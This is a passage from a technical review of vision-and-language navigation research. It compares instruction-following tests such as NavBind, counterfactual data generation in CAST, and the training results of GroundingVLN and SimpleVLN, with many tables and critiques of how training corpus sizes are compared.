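| None | 55.97 | 48.51 | 58.21 | 50.00 |
| 50% | 50.00 | 44.03 | 49.25 | 48.51 |
| 90% | 35.82 | 21.64 | 15.67 | 14.18 |

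The percentages are consistent with a sample of 134 episodes, which gives each a standard error of about 4 points. Most of the differences between the first two rows could therefore be chance, but the drop at 90% is clear. CorrectNav's individual decisions changed substantially when its memory was blurred, yet it had the highest success rate under heavy blurring. AwareVLN's decisions changed less, but its success rate fell the most. A navigator can recover from a changed movement, and small changes can add up to a failure.

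Makowski and colleagues did not run complete episodes with altered instructions, so there is no matching table for language. They showed that direction words inside DualVLN still affect its movements, even though it outputs symbols instead of words. When they strengthened the internal units associated with "left" and weakened those associated with "right", left turns rose by 7.8% and right turns fell by 3.0%. This test used only five episodes. It shows that the model contains a link between words and movements, but it does not show that an instruction reliably activates that link.

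### Sensitivity is not obedience

An agent can respond strongly to an instruction without following it. The table compares four hypothetical agents at a fork where they can go only left or right. Each takes the branch to which it assigns the higher probability.

| Agent (invented) | P(left) when told left | P(left) when told right | Average difference | Branches taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the instruction | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | Left, left |
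| Shifts the wrong way | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.90 | Left, left |
| Shifts the right way, but not enough | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | Left, left |
| Obeys | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.20 | Left, right |

The second and third agents are equally sensitive, since their probabilities change by the same amount. Only the sign of NavBind's likelihood difference distinguishes them, so the difference is a better test of instruction-following than the unsigned measure that Makowski and colleagues use.

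But the third agent also shows that a positive difference is not enough to establish that an agent follows its instructions. Its average of 0.90 is higher than StreamVLN's 0.836, and it passes the Both+ test, yet it goes left whichever way it is told to go. The Δ score introduced earlier is 0.30 for this agent and 0.80 for the one that obeys. A complete test would also report how often each agent takes the instructed branch, and how often it does so for both instructions.

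Sun and colleagues do not report how often each navigator matched the correct actions for both endings, but their results set an upper limit. StreamVLN generated identical actions under both endings in 32.4% of contexts. Since the correct actions always differ, it can have matched them for both endings in at most 67.6% of contexts. The limit is 69.3% for JanusVLN, 74.5% for FutureNav and 14.2% for Uni-NaVid. These limits apply only to the first four actions, and a navigator could still take the correct branch after a slightly different start.

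FutureNav has the highest limit, but its actions also change when they should stay the same. Sun and colleagues kept the ending fixed and replaced the agent's history and completed text with those from the other route. The next four correct actions were the same in both cases.

| Navigator | Actions changed with a different ending (%) | Actions changed with a different history (%) |
|---|---|---|
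| StreamVLN | 67.6 | 48.6 |
| JanusVLN | 69.3 | 74.8 |
| FutureNav | 74.5 | 72.3 |

JanusVLN and FutureNav changed their actions about as often when the correct actions stayed the same as when the correct actions changed. The two columns are not perfectly comparable, because a different history replaces many images as well as text and so is a larger change than a different ending. Still, they suggest that much of the change in these two navigators' actions is instability. When the ending changed, StreamVLN changed its actions less often than FutureNav, but the changes in its probabilities favoured the instructed branch more strongly.

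### Corrupted instructions

Other tests measure whether navigators keep working when their input is damaged. The *NavTrust* benchmark (2026) corrupts the colour images, depth measurements and instructions given to seven navigation systems, including Uni-NaVid and ETPNav, an older navigator that plans over a map. Performance fell substantially under realistic corruption. The benchmark also compares four ways of making the systems more robust.

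These losses are evidence that navigators can be fragile, but they don't show whether navigators follow their instructions. Sun and colleagues point out that NavTrust keeps the intended route the same when it changes the instruction, so the ideal agent would make the same movements as before. An agent that ignored its instructions altogether would do the same, and would appear perfectly robust to corrupted text. In NavBind, the instruction's new ending describes a different route, so the agent should change direction.

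A navigator needs to pass both kinds of test. It should keep the same route if a user misspells "kitchen" or rephrases a sentence, but change the route if the user replaces "kitchen" with "bedroom". Training an agent only to tolerate altered text could make it less responsive to changes in meaning.

Sun and colleagues also discuss R2RIE-CE, an earlier benchmark that inserts wrong directions, objects and rooms into instructions to test whether agents can detect errors. An altered instruction might not describe a route that exists, so an agent that fails may have followed the wrong words faithfully. NavBind avoids this problem by taking both endings from real routes.

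### The same gap in robot arms

Tests on robot arms show more clearly that a model can respond to a change in its instruction without following it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four models on LIBERO-Object, the part of LIBERO in which a robot picks up a particular item. They changed only the requested item, to another that was visible and within reach. The robots went for the original item in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. Two of the models also controlled a real arm, which went for the original item in 80.8% and 94.2% of trials.

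The models did respond to language. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence, the success rate of one model, GR00T N1.7, fell from 98.5% to 52.8%. Yet the same model went for a newly requested item only 1.3% of the time. A test that only removed or scrambled the text would have shown that the model depended heavily on language, but would have missed this failure.

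Jiang and colleagues could also identify the requested item almost perfectly from the internal representations of two of the models. They describe this as information that the model encodes but does not use to control the action. The result is less surprising than it sounds, because they took the representations from the positions of the instruction's words, where some trace of the item's name almost certainly remains. It does show that the name had not disappeared by that point.

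This failure is likely on LIBERO-Object, where a model can infer the task from the scene alone. In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed this shortcut by training models on 75 tasks in six types of scene, with up to 16 tasks in the same scene. The uncertainty about the task once the scene is known, H(ℓ | v) from the earlier discussion of robot arms, was 3.78 bits, compared with 0.88 bits for LIBERO.

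Guo and colleagues scored intent separately from execution, so a robot received credit for choosing the right object even if it then dropped it. On tasks that depended on spatial relations, such as picking up the object to the left of another, the model π0.5 scored 99.1% for intent in the arrangements it had trained on. It scored 16.0% when given an empty instruction, so it had learned to use the text. But when the researchers swapped the objects' positions, its score fell to 45.5%, and the score of an older version, π0, fell from 98.2% to zero. The older model had apparently learned which place to reach for when given a particular sentence, without learning what the sentence meant.

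A navigator could do something similar at forks in familiar buildings, which is another reason to report NavBind's results in unseen buildings separately. Ambiguous training scenes encouraged the robots to use their instructions but did not ensure that they learned how the words relate to the objects.

RoboFollow also includes a small experiment on data size. Guo and colleagues trained π0.5 on 16 tasks with either 25 or 50 demonstrations of each:

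| Test | Intent with 25 demonstrations (%) | Intent with 50 demonstrations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same arrangement and instructions as in training | 88.4 | 93.6 |
| Objects in new positions | 69.8 | 75.7 |
| New combinations of familiar words | 33.5 | 37.8 |
| New positions and new combinations | 39.8 | 45.8 |

Doubling the data made the model better at choosing the right object, raising every score by 4 to 6 points. The gap between scores on familiar instructions and on new combinations stayed about the same, at 54.9 points with the smaller set and 55.8 with the larger one.

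The experiment used only two dataset sizes and repeated the same tasks in the same scenes, so it resembles adding routes in one building more than adding buildings. Guo and colleagues did not test a greater variety of training layouts. Using more phrasings of each instruction had mixed effects. Going from one phrasing to five raised the score for new positions from 72.8% to 79.0%, but the score for new combinations rose from 31.6% to 37.8% with three phrasings and fell back to 32.0% with five.

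LangForce, a training method that Lian and colleagues designed to make a robot's actions depend more on language, did not solve the problem either. When Guo and colleagues tested it, it scored 65.1% for intent in the trained arrangement, 18.6% for new combinations of words, and zero when both the positions and the combinations were new. This shows that strengthening the statistical link between text and actions is not enough if the model learns the wrong link.

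### What the training data can explain

The four navigators in NavBind were trained on very different data. Sun and colleagues probably tested the versions of JanusVLN and FutureNav trained without external navigation data, because the success rates they list match those versions. The table describes those versions.

| Navigator | Navigation training data | Both+ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | About 3.6 million external samples | 29.15 |
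| StreamVLN | 450,000 video clips from R2R, RxR and the synthetic EnvDrop data; 300,000 from ScaleVLN; 240,000 corrections of its own mistakes | 80.38 |
| JanusVLN | Routes from R2R-CE and RxR-CE only | 72.88 |
| FutureNav | Routes from R2R-CE and RxR-CE only, about 2.4 million samples | 70.60 |

StreamVLN's training data also included 248,000 questions about videos and 230,000 examples of mixed images and text. The sizes in the table are not directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues put StreamVLN's external data at about 26 million samples, while Wei and colleagues count it in hundreds of thousands of clips.

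JanusVLN and FutureNav still give some useful evidence. If Sun and colleagues tested the versions without external data, then an agent can respond in the right direction at more than 70% of these forks without any large synthetic dataset. StreamVLN's higher score is consistent with a benefit from synthetic data. However, Uni-NaVid's low score shows that a large external dataset does not guarantee a strong response.

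These results don't isolate the effect of scale. FutureNav has 4 billion parameters and the other three navigators have 7 billion. The four start from different pretrained models and store past views in different ways. JanusVLN keeps separate memories for the meaning of a scene and its spatial layout, and FutureNav learns to predict spatial features of its next view. Uni-NaVid and StreamVLN generate several actions at a time, while the other two generate one. Any of these differences could affect how a navigator responds at a fork.

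JanusVLN and FutureNav would allow a better comparison because each already has a second version trained with more than 10 million external samples. The added data raised JanusVLN's success rate on R2R-CE from 52.8% to 60.5%. Sun and colleagues did not compare the two versions of either navigator, and Makowski and colleagues did not vary the amount of training data. Running NavBind on both versions, at forks in unseen buildings where only a landmark identifies the branch, would show whether the added data improved the use of instructions as well as the success rate. Separating the effects of FutureNav's two kinds of external data, ScaleVLN and corrections of the agent's own mistakes, would require a third version trained with only one of them.

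## Generating instructions for the route not taken: CAST (2025)

The generators behind MARVAL, ScaleVLN and SRDF describe routes that a sampling rule has already chosen. For *CAST* (Counterfactual Augmentation with Synthetic Trajectories), Glossop, Chen and colleagues gave a vision-language model recordings of real robots and had it write instructions for things the robots could have done instead. They then generated a short sequence of movements to match each new instruction.

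Most robot recordings contain only one outcome for each view. A robot drives down a hallway once, so a navigator can learn to predict its next movement from the image alone. CAST adds other instructions and other correct movements for the same image. *Counterfactual Vision-and-Language Navigation via Adversarial Path Sampler* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used the word "counterfactual" differently, for the difficult routes mentioned earlier.

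### From one recording to several instructions

The recordings come from GNM, a collection of indoor and outdoor drives by small wheeled robots, four-legged robots and larger off-road vehicles. They have no written instructions. Glossop and colleagues processed them in five steps:

1. **Divide the drive.** A simple program cuts each recording where the robot turns, or after ten steps without a turn. It labels each segment with one of six commands: turn left, turn right, adjust left, adjust right, go forward or stop.
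2. **Describe what happened.** GPT-4o writes instructions that fit the whole drive, called hindsight labels. In a second pass, it sees the command labels too and filters out instructions that contradict them.
3. **Propose alternatives.** GPT-4o receives the image at the start of each segment, chooses a point, and writes an instruction that the robot could have followed from there. It also names the command that would begin the new behaviour.
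4. **Generate the movements.** A small separate policy, trained to follow only the six commands, receives the image and the command and produces a short sequence of movements.
5. **Join the two parts.** The recorded drive up to the chosen point, followed by the generated movements, becomes a new training example with the new instruction.

The small policy is easy to train because its commands come directly from the robots' own movements. It doesn't have to learn what a door is, because GPT-4o interprets the instruction and the policy only generates a right turn suited to that particular place.

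In one example from the prompt for GPT-4o, a robot goes forward for two segments and then turns left, following the instruction "Move towards the door on the left". The alternative at the start of the second segment is to turn right, with the instruction "Move away from the door on the left". Without this alternative, the image at that point is always paired with moving forward, so a navigator could predict the movement without reading the instruction. With it, the same image is paired with two movements. If both are equally common in training, a navigator that ignores the text can do no better than an average loss of ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), while one that reads correctly can reduce the loss to zero. Both instructions contain "door" and "left", so the navigator also has to distinguish "towards" from "away from".

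Glossop and colleagues justify the method with the same mutual information as in the earlier fork example. With c for the simple command, they show that

$$I(a;\ell\mid v)\ \ge\ H(c\mid v)-H(c\mid \ell,v).$$

This holds because the movements determine the command, so the instruction can't carry more information about the command than about the movements. The first term on the right grows when one view is paired with many different commands. The second shrinks when the instruction makes the correct command clear.

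However, a dataset that contained only "turn left", "turn right" and the other four commands could reach the bound's maximum of ln 6, about 1.79 nats, without mentioning any landmarks. CAST teaches anything about chairs and doors only because GPT-4o mentions them in the instructions it generates.

### Tests on a real robot

Glossop and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, on the full dataset and called the result CounterfactualVLA. For comparison, they fine-tuned a "standard VLA" in the same way on the same recordings, using only the hindsight labels. They tested each model on 27 instructions, five times each, in an office hallway, a kitchen and common area, and a public park.

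There were three kinds of instructions. Object navigation instructions, such as "Move to the orange chair", required the robot to get within 50 centimetres of the target. Continuous instructions, such as "Move along the white wall", required it to stay near a structure or keep up a behaviour for at least 2 metres. Referential instructions required it to pass on the correct side of something or find an object by its position.

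Of the three other baselines, one was a smaller network trained on the CAST data. In another, a vision-language model chose among the six commands while the robot was driving, and CAST's small policy carried them out. The third, CoNVOI, has a vision-language model pick a path through numbered points on the image and uses a laser scanner to avoid obstacles. The success rates below come from adding up the published results for each instruction. CoNVOI's column covers only the 18 indoor instructions, because technical failures prevented its outdoor tests.

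| Success (%) | CounterfactualVLA | Standard VLA | Smaller network, CAST data | Commands chosen while driving | CoNVOI, indoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 53 | 16 | 40 | 16 | 67 |
| Continuous | 60 | 4 | 18 | 18 | 20 |
| Referential | 38 | 31 | 40 | 24 | 40 |
| All | 50 | 17 | 33 | 19 | 42 |

The paper's summary differs slightly from the detailed results. It gives CounterfactualVLA a success rate of 53% and an improvement of 27%, which would put the standard VLA at about 26% if the improvement is in percentage points. The project page, *Counterfactual Labels Improve Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models*, also describes the success rate as doubled, though it almost triples in the detailed results. On the 18 indoor instructions, CounterfactualVLA succeeded 57% of the time, about 14 percentage points more than CoNVOI.

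The object navigation tests give the best evidence of whether the models follow landmarks in their instructions. Instructions like "Move to the purple cushion" contain no direction words, and the objects stood on opposite sides of the robot's starting position, so a robot that always headed the same way could not reach all of them. Indoors, CounterfactualVLA reached the right object in 21 of 30 attempts, compared with 5 of 30 for the standard VLA. In the park, CounterfactualVLA succeeded in 3 of 15 attempts and the standard VLA in 2 of 15, so the advantage did not extend to trees and outdoor stairs.

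Some of this improvement may come from new driving skills instead of better instruction following. According to the project page, robots in the recordings mostly drove down the middle of hallways and kept to open areas. CAST added examples of approaching objects and following walls. A standard VLA might understand "glass wall on the left" and still fail because its training data had few examples of driving close to a wall. Its 4% success rate on continuous tasks is as consistent with this explanation as with ignoring the text. Recording which side the robot chose, even on failed attempts, would help distinguish the two.

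Four pairs of instructions come close to such a test because each pair differs only in "left" and "right". For the pairs about a chair, a pole and a glass wall, CounterfactualVLA succeeded in 17 of 30 attempts and the standard VLA in 2. But for the fourth pair, about passing a pillar, the standard VLA succeeded in all 10 attempts, five on each side, and CounterfactualVLA in 2.

That result is hard to reconcile with Glossop and colleagues' conclusion that the standard VLA largely ignored language. If the agent started from the same place for both instructions, ignored them, and went left with some fixed probability, it would have at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. Either the standard VLA used the words at the pillar, or the scoring did not properly distinguish the two sides. Glossop and colleagues do not explain the result.

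### The missing comparison with ordinary data

The comparison between the two VLAs controls for base model, images and fine-tuning procedure, but not for the number of labels. CAST contains about 16,000 recorded drives, 65,000 hindsight labels and 86,000 counterfactual movement sequences, so CounterfactualVLA had roughly 2.3 times as many labelled items as the standard VLA. Its text was also more varied, and some of its movements came from a second trained policy.

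Glossop and colleagues do not report training a model on the same amount of ordinary relabelled data. Two such comparisons would be useful. In one, GPT-4o would write 86,000 more instructions for the drives that actually took place, to test whether more text is enough. In the other, the small policy would generate 86,000 sequences from the commands the robots followed. If CounterfactualVLA still did better than a model trained on this second set, neither the extra volume nor the generated movements could explain its advantage.

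The closest experiment with a fixed amount of data used a robot arm. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected 400 demonstrations in two ways. One set repeated a single arrangement of objects, and the other divided the demonstrations among four arrangements, so that the same instruction required different movements. With objects in new positions, the arm succeeded in 3 of 40 trials after training on the first set and 30 of 40 after training on the second. When each training update also combined matching examples from different arrangements, it succeeded in 35 of 40.

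This is strong evidence that well-chosen variety helps more than repetition, but it doesn't show that the arm got better at using its instructions. The instruction stayed the same while the scene changed, so the arm had to learn to respond to the scene. CAST instead keeps the view fixed and changes the instruction, so the robot needs the instruction to choose the right action.

To learn a landmark, an agent needs to see different instructions in the same scene and the same instruction in different scenes. If the chair is always on the left when the agent sees "go to the chair", it can learn that the sentence means "turn left". CAST can provide the same instruction in different scenes only to the extent that similar instructions happen to appear in different recordings.

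### Short branches, wrong labels and too few choices

CAST's alternative movements cover only a short distance. The model predicts eight steps at a time, and Sun and colleagues note in NavBind that the branches have a short horizon. They are short because a robot that turned left has no pictures of what it would have seen after turning right. CAST can therefore teach an agent which way to start, but the new branch contains no later landmarks, second turn or view of the stopping place. The test instructions were short for the same reason, and most described a single movement relative to one object. The results do not show that the method would help with RxR's long instructions.

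Many of the labels are also wrong. Human judges checked whether the objects, the motion and the relation between them were correct, and accepted about 60% of the hindsight labels and 70% of the counterfactual ones. The counterfactual labels may be more accurate because GPT-4o could choose the places where an alternative was easy to describe. The baseline that picked commands while driving could not choose places this way and did much worse, though it also used a different model, Google's Gemini 1.5.

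Such errors weaken the incentive to read the instruction, as in the earlier fork example. If 3 in 10 instructions at the door describe the other movement, reading lowers the loss by about 0.08 nats, compared with 0.69 if all of them are correct. The errors probably do less harm than this in practice, because a label that gives the wrong colour for a chair can still match the direction of travel.

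Generating movements can also introduce errors. *CounterAlign* (2026), a later method, avoids this by keeping the recorded view and action and replacing the instruction with one from elsewhere in the dataset to create a mismatch. It uses only instructions moderately similar to the original, since a very different one would be too easy to reject and a very similar one might still be correct. These examples train a separate model to recognize mismatches, but they do not show the robot what it should have done.

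CAST also needs places where the robot could do several things. In a narrow corridor, the only alternatives may be to stop or drift towards one wall. GPT-4o judges from the image whether an alternative is possible, and no robot or simulator checks the generated path. If GPT-4o proposes a right turn where there is only a wall, the small policy may produce a path that avoids the wall but doesn't match the instruction.

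### Aiming generation at forks

CAST is both a synthetic dataset and a targeted grounding method, so the two approaches can be combined. Data generation can focus on places where several routes are possible and the agent needs the instruction to choose one.

Simulated buildings are better suited to this than recorded drives, because the navigation graph lists the exits and the agent can see what lies beyond each one. The alternative branches could therefore be complete routes. ScaleVLN already includes every shortest route of the right length, so many of its routes must overlap for a while and then separate. But its generator described each route on its own, so the instructions need not mention what distinguishes one branch from the other. A generator given both branches could write "the door by the piano" for one and "the door by the desk" for the other.

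Existing pairs may be useful even without new text. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, the original demonstrations include the same instruction in scenes that require different actions. Chen and colleagues trained on these matching demonstrations together and raised the rate of completing five tasks in a row from 58% to 76%, though they trained each method only once.

The pairs have to differ in what the agent should learn to read. In another simulated test, Chen and colleagues varied where the destinations were, but every instruction in that group of tasks was about a bowl. When they asked for a new destination, the model wrongly completed the original placement in 3 of 30 trials, down from 29 of 30. When they changed the name of the object, it still picked up the bowl. A navigation dataset whose forks differ only in "left" and "right" could teach landmarks just as poorly.

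The share of such examples in the training mix probably also matters. Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, trained a robot-arm model on five new tasks in scenes where several instructions were possible, plus one ordinary task. Its success on the new tasks rose from 0% to 28%. When they added ordinary demonstrations, increasing the total from 300 to about 2,000, success reached only 4%. Both runs had the same number of training steps, so the model saw each targeted demonstration about a seventh as often, and this alone could explain the drop. CAST's 86,000 sequences would be less than 2% of a dataset the size of ScaleVLN, so training a navigator on both would probably require sampling CAST's sequences at a rate above their share of the data.

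## Grounded supervision against corpus size: GroundingVLN (2026)

CAST ties words to views by changing the instructions a navigator trains on, while *GroundingVLN* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) changes what the navigator writes before it moves. Li and colleagues trained a vision-language model to point at landmarks in the image as it reasons, and then at the spot on the floor where it will go next. With 188,000 training samples, it succeeded 69.9% of the time on R2R-CE, more often than systems trained on over 10 million samples. Li and colleagues credit better supervision and execution, not a larger corpus. However, GroundingVLN also differs from those systems in its cameras, planner and pretrained model, and SimpleVLN later scored higher without pointing.

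### From an instruction to a pixel

GroundingVLN first splits the instruction into an ordered list of subtasks. Before each decision, it then writes down:

1. how far it has travelled, how it has turned and which landmarks it has seen;
2. what it can see now that matters for the instruction;
3. which parts of the current subtask it has finished;
4. what to do next, starting from the earliest unfinished part.

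When the model uses a visible landmark as evidence, it includes the landmark's image coordinates, so a reader can check whether the coordinates given for a "sink" match a sink in the image. A separate tag marks landmarks it has already pointed to. Earlier navigators such as MARVAL also estimated their progress, but only as a number.

The model then chooses to move, turn or stop. A turn is always 90 or 180 degrees. To move, the model picks a pixel on the floor. A separate planner uses a depth camera to convert the pixel into a position in the building. The planner then finds a path around obstacles, using a map it builds as it goes, and drives the robot there. The language model runs only about nine times per episode.

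In GroundingVLN's training, the correct pixel always lies within the current subtask. DualVLN, an earlier navigator that also picks pixels, learned to choose the farthest visible point on the route. If the instruction is to walk to the piano and then turn left, that point could be past the turn. GroundingVLN's training target is no farther than the piano, so the model has to identify where one part of the instruction ends and the next begins.

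### How the training samples were made

The 188,000 samples come from 21,000 R2R and RxR routes, or about nine decisions per route. Li and colleagues produced them in four steps:

1. Drive each route in the simulator with the same planner the finished system uses. Save a decision at each reference point, before and after large turns, and after about 3 metres of travel.
2. Have a teacher model, the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, divide the instruction into subtasks and match each one to a stretch of the route. Each subtask must be an exact piece of the original text.
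3. Have the teacher point to the relevant landmarks. Depth measurements give each landmark a position in 3D, and SAM 3, a model that outlines objects in images, tracks it through later views. The procedure accepts a new position only within 2 metres of the old one, so that one chair does not turn into another.
4. Compute the correct action and pixel from the route itself, then have the teacher write the reasoning around them.

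The last step protects the movement labels from the teacher's mistakes. It also means the teacher already had the answer when it wrote the reasoning. A model trained on such text learns to write reasons that agree with its action, but it could still choose the action by habit. Li and colleagues acknowledge occasional errors and omissions in the landmark labels but do not give an error rate.

### What the reinforcement learning rewards

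After one pass through this data, Li and colleagues trained the model further on 16,000 of the samples with a method they call GEAR. The model writes eight answers for each decision, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. When the correct goal is at least 2 metres away, a valid pixel's score is

$$Q = 0.25\,e^{-2d_\perp^2}+0.35\,e^{-0.89\,\Delta s^2}+0.40\,e^{-d_e^2/2}.$$

All distances are in metres. The chosen point is d⊥ to the side of the route, Δs too far or not far enough along it, and d_e from the correct goal in a straight line. Points on walls or furniture, or more than 1.5 metres to the side of the route, are invalid. The reward for a decision to move is then

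$$R = 0.30\,R_{act}+0.20\,R_{task}+0.50\,R_{goal}.$$

R_act is 1 if moving was the right action. R_task is 1 if the model names the current subtask correctly and −1 otherwise. R_goal is 2Q − 1 for a valid pixel and −1 for an invalid one. If the action and subtask are both right, the total is Q. A point on the route but 0.75 metres short of the goal scores about 0.76, and a walkable point well down the wrong branch scores 0. Naming the wrong subtask lowers the total by 0.4.

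Pointing correctly to all the required landmarks adds only 0.10 to the reward, and only when the decision is also correct. GEAR therefore mainly rewards choosing the right place to walk. This encourages the model to read the instruction at a fork, since the instruction determines which branch is right. But each training decision has only one instruction, so a model that guesses the branch from habit gets the same reward when it guesses correctly. CAST's paired instructions were meant to prevent this.

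### The corpus comparison

Li and colleagues compared GroundingVLN with smaller and larger versions of two other navigators. The sample counts are the reported ones.

| Navigator | Reported samples | R2R-CE SR (%) | RxR-CE SR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamVLN, R2R and RxR only | – | 45.6 | – |
| StreamVLN, full data | About 26.3 million | 56.9 | 52.9 |
| JanusVLN, R2R and RxR only | – | 52.8 | 51.4 |
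| JanusVLN, full data | 10.69 million | 60.5 | 56.2 |
| GroundingVLN | 188,000 | 69.9 | 75.1 |

A larger corpus explains only part of StreamVLN's rise of about 11 points. According to Wei and colleagues, the version with 45.6% success had trained only on correct routes. Adding questions about videos and corrections of the navigator's own mistakes raised success to 50.8%, and using mixed images and text for part of the general data raised it to 52.8%. Adding ScaleVLN then raised it to 56.4%, which their results tables now give in place of 56.9%. With ScaleVLN but without the corrections, success was 50.2%.

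The starting point is also uncertain, because *JanusVLN* lists an almost identical StreamVLN result, 45.5%, as already using about 10 million samples from the synthetic EnvDrop data. JanusVLN's own extra data combines 9.2 million samples from ScaleVLN with 1.5 million from corrections on R2R and RxR routes, and no reported run separates their effects.

The sample counts are not comparable. JanusVLN's 10.69 million counts every action separately and leaves out the standard R2R and RxR training data. By that rule, GroundingVLN's count would be zero, because all its samples come from R2R and RxR routes. *GlanceNav* (2026), a paper on another navigator, puts the R2R-CE and English RxR-CE training data at 30,815 episodes and 3.13 million actions, or about 102 actions per episode. At that rate, GroundingVLN's 21,000 routes contain roughly 2.1 million actions. With the standard routes included,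 JanusVLN's data would contain about 13.8 million, which is about 6.5 times as many rather than the 57 times implied by the reported figures.

The abstract's claim that GroundingVLN needed only 0.9% of the strongest baseline's data has a similar problem. The baseline, ABot-N0, reports 16.9 million complete routes for five kinds of navigation and 5 million reasoning examples. Much of that data was for tasks other than following a route description, so the total is a poor measure of how much ABot-N0 needed for R2R and RxR. Li and colleagues point out that counting ABot-N0's decisions instead of its routes could make the percentage even smaller.

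### What the ablations isolate

Li and colleagues also tested GroundingVLN without some of its parts on R2R-CE in unseen buildings:

| Version | SR (%) | SPL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 69.9 | 64.1 |
| No subtask decomposition | 68.1 | 62.2 |
| GEAR scores pixel distance in the image only | 66.2 | 60.7 |
| No landmark coordinates in the reasoning | 66.1 | 62.8 |
| No alignment of landmarks across views | 62.2 | 58.1 |
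| No GEAR | 57.2 | 49.5 |

Removing the landmark coordinates is the most direct test of grounded reasoning, because the cameras, planner and pretrained model stay the same. It lowered the success rate by 3.8 points, much less than GroundingVLN's 17.1-point lead over the smaller JanusVLN. The model still had to point to a place on the floor, so the test removed only part of what Li and colleagues mean by grounding. Each success rate has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the 1.8-point drop from removing subtask decomposition is hard to distinguish from chance.

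Poorly aligned landmarks did more harm than having no landmark coordinates. A model that has learned to treat two similar chairs as one may mistakenly count the chair in the instruction as already passed. The older instructions in MARVAL's training data did similar harm.

Removing GEAR reduced GroundingVLN's success rate the most, by 12.7 points to 57.2%. That is lower than the full JanusVLN's rate, even though GroundingVLN still had its grounded training data, depth camera and planner. GEAR combines rewards for actions, progress, position and landmarks, so the drop can't be attributed to grounding alone.

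Li and colleagues list a version of DualVLN in which the simulator's shortest-path program carries out the model's pixel goals. It succeeded on 60.9% of R2R-CE episodes, compared with 64.3% for the standard DualVLN, so near-perfect execution is not enough to reach 69.9%. This comparison only partly controls for the planner's effect, because DualVLN learned to choose different goals and started from a different pretrained model.

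Adding realistic noise to the depth measurements lowered GroundingVLN's success to 65.5%. This shows that the system can tolerate an imperfect sensor, but it still used depth, which many of its competitors do not. Li and colleagues report no version with only a front camera, ordinary movement commands instead of pixels, another pretrained model, or more training routes.

### SimpleVLN: the same kind of model without the pointing

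*SimpleVLN* (Hong, Cai and colleagues, October 2026) showed how well a pretrained model could navigate with no changes to its architecture. The model receives the instruction, the current image from a single front camera and up to eight earlier images. It directly outputs a short sequence of movements, such as two steps forward and a left turn, and uses no depth data, map or written reasoning.

Its training has three stages. The model first imitates correct routes from R2R and RxR. It then trains on those routes, ScaleVLN, and examples collected from its own attempts. If an attempt strays far from the reference route, the correct route goes into the training set. Otherwise, the attempt itself goes in. The last stage is reinforcement learning on new tasks in the training buildings, with instructions that a language model wrote from the turns, rooms and objects along each route. The model receives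 a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

The table reports results for the version built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. It includes the oracle success rate (OSR), which also counts an episode as a success if the agent passed the goal without stopping.

| Training | R2R-CE OSR (%) | R2R-CE SR (%) | RxR-CE SR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2R and RxR | 63.4 | 56.7 | 54.5 |
| Plus ScaleVLN | 68.4 | 57.9 | 55.3 |
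| Plus its own attempts | 74.3 | 65.4 | 63.4 |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 79.4 | 73.8 | 75.1 |

Adding ScaleVLN to the training data made SimpleVLN pass near the goal more often but raised its success rate by only 1.2 points on R2R-CE and 0.8 on RxR-CE. Adding examples from SimpleVLN's own attempts raised it by a further 7.5 and 8.1 points. In both SimpleVLN and StreamVLN, learning from the navigator's own behaviour accounts for gains that someone comparing only corpus sizes would attribute to synthetic routes. Hong and colleagues did not test the attempts without ScaleVLN, so the order of the additions may matter.

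The largest SimpleVLN, with 9 billion parameters, succeeded 76.7% of the time on R2R-CE and 80.1% on RxR-CE, both higher than GroundingVLN's rates. Hong and colleagues do not report the total number of training samples, so SimpleVLN can't be compared by corpus size.

### Comparing like with like

Hong and colleagues also trained a version based on Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters, the same model GroundingVLN starts from. This removes one of the most important differences between the systems.

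| | GroundingVLN | SimpleVLN |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Left, front and right views, plus depth for the planner | Front view |
| Training before reinforcement learning | R2R and RxR, with grounded reasoning | R2R, RxR, ScaleVLN and its own attempts |
| Reinforcement learning | Scores single decisions | Scores whole episodes |
| R2R-CE SR before reinforcement learning (%) | 57.2 | 67.1 |
| R2R-CE SR after (%) | 69.9 | 76.3 |
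| RxR-CE SR after (%) | 75.1 | 79.2 |
| RxR-CE nDTW after (%) | 75.3 | 80.3 |

SimpleVLN's lead shows that a navigator can reach these success rates without writing out landmark coordinates. It does not show that a larger corpus helps more than grounded supervision, because SimpleVLN also trained on its own attempts, while GroundingVLN did not, and the ScaleVLN data seems to have contributed little.

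The two results with the most closely matched training data are SimpleVLN's 56.7%, after imitating only R2R and RxR, and GroundingVLN's 57.2%, before GEAR. At that stage, GroundingVLN's grounded reasoning, wider view and mapping planner gave no clear advantage over SimpleVLN's method of predicting movements from one camera. For that result, SimpleVLN used the older Qwen3-VL, which probably put it at a slight disadvantage, but it may also have trained on more of the R2R and RxR routes.

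SimpleVLN's results also show how much the pretrained model matters. Before reinforcement learning, SimpleVLN succeeded 59.1% of the time on R2R-CE when built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, which JanusVLN also uses, and 67.1% when built on the smaller, newer Qwen3.5. If the training was otherwise the same, the newer model accounts for 8 points, compared with GroundingVLN's 9.4-point lead over the full JanusVLN.

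GroundingVLN's wider view probably helps as well. In Hong and colleagues' results for Qwen-RobotNav, another navigator, replacing a single camera view with a panorama raised success on R2R-CE by 2.6 points in the smaller model and 6.4 in the larger one. We can't just subtract these gains from GroundingVLN's lead, because it sees less than a full panorama and the effects of cameras and pretrained models may overlap. But the gains are large enough that its lead over JanusVLN is not good evidence for favoring grounding over scale.

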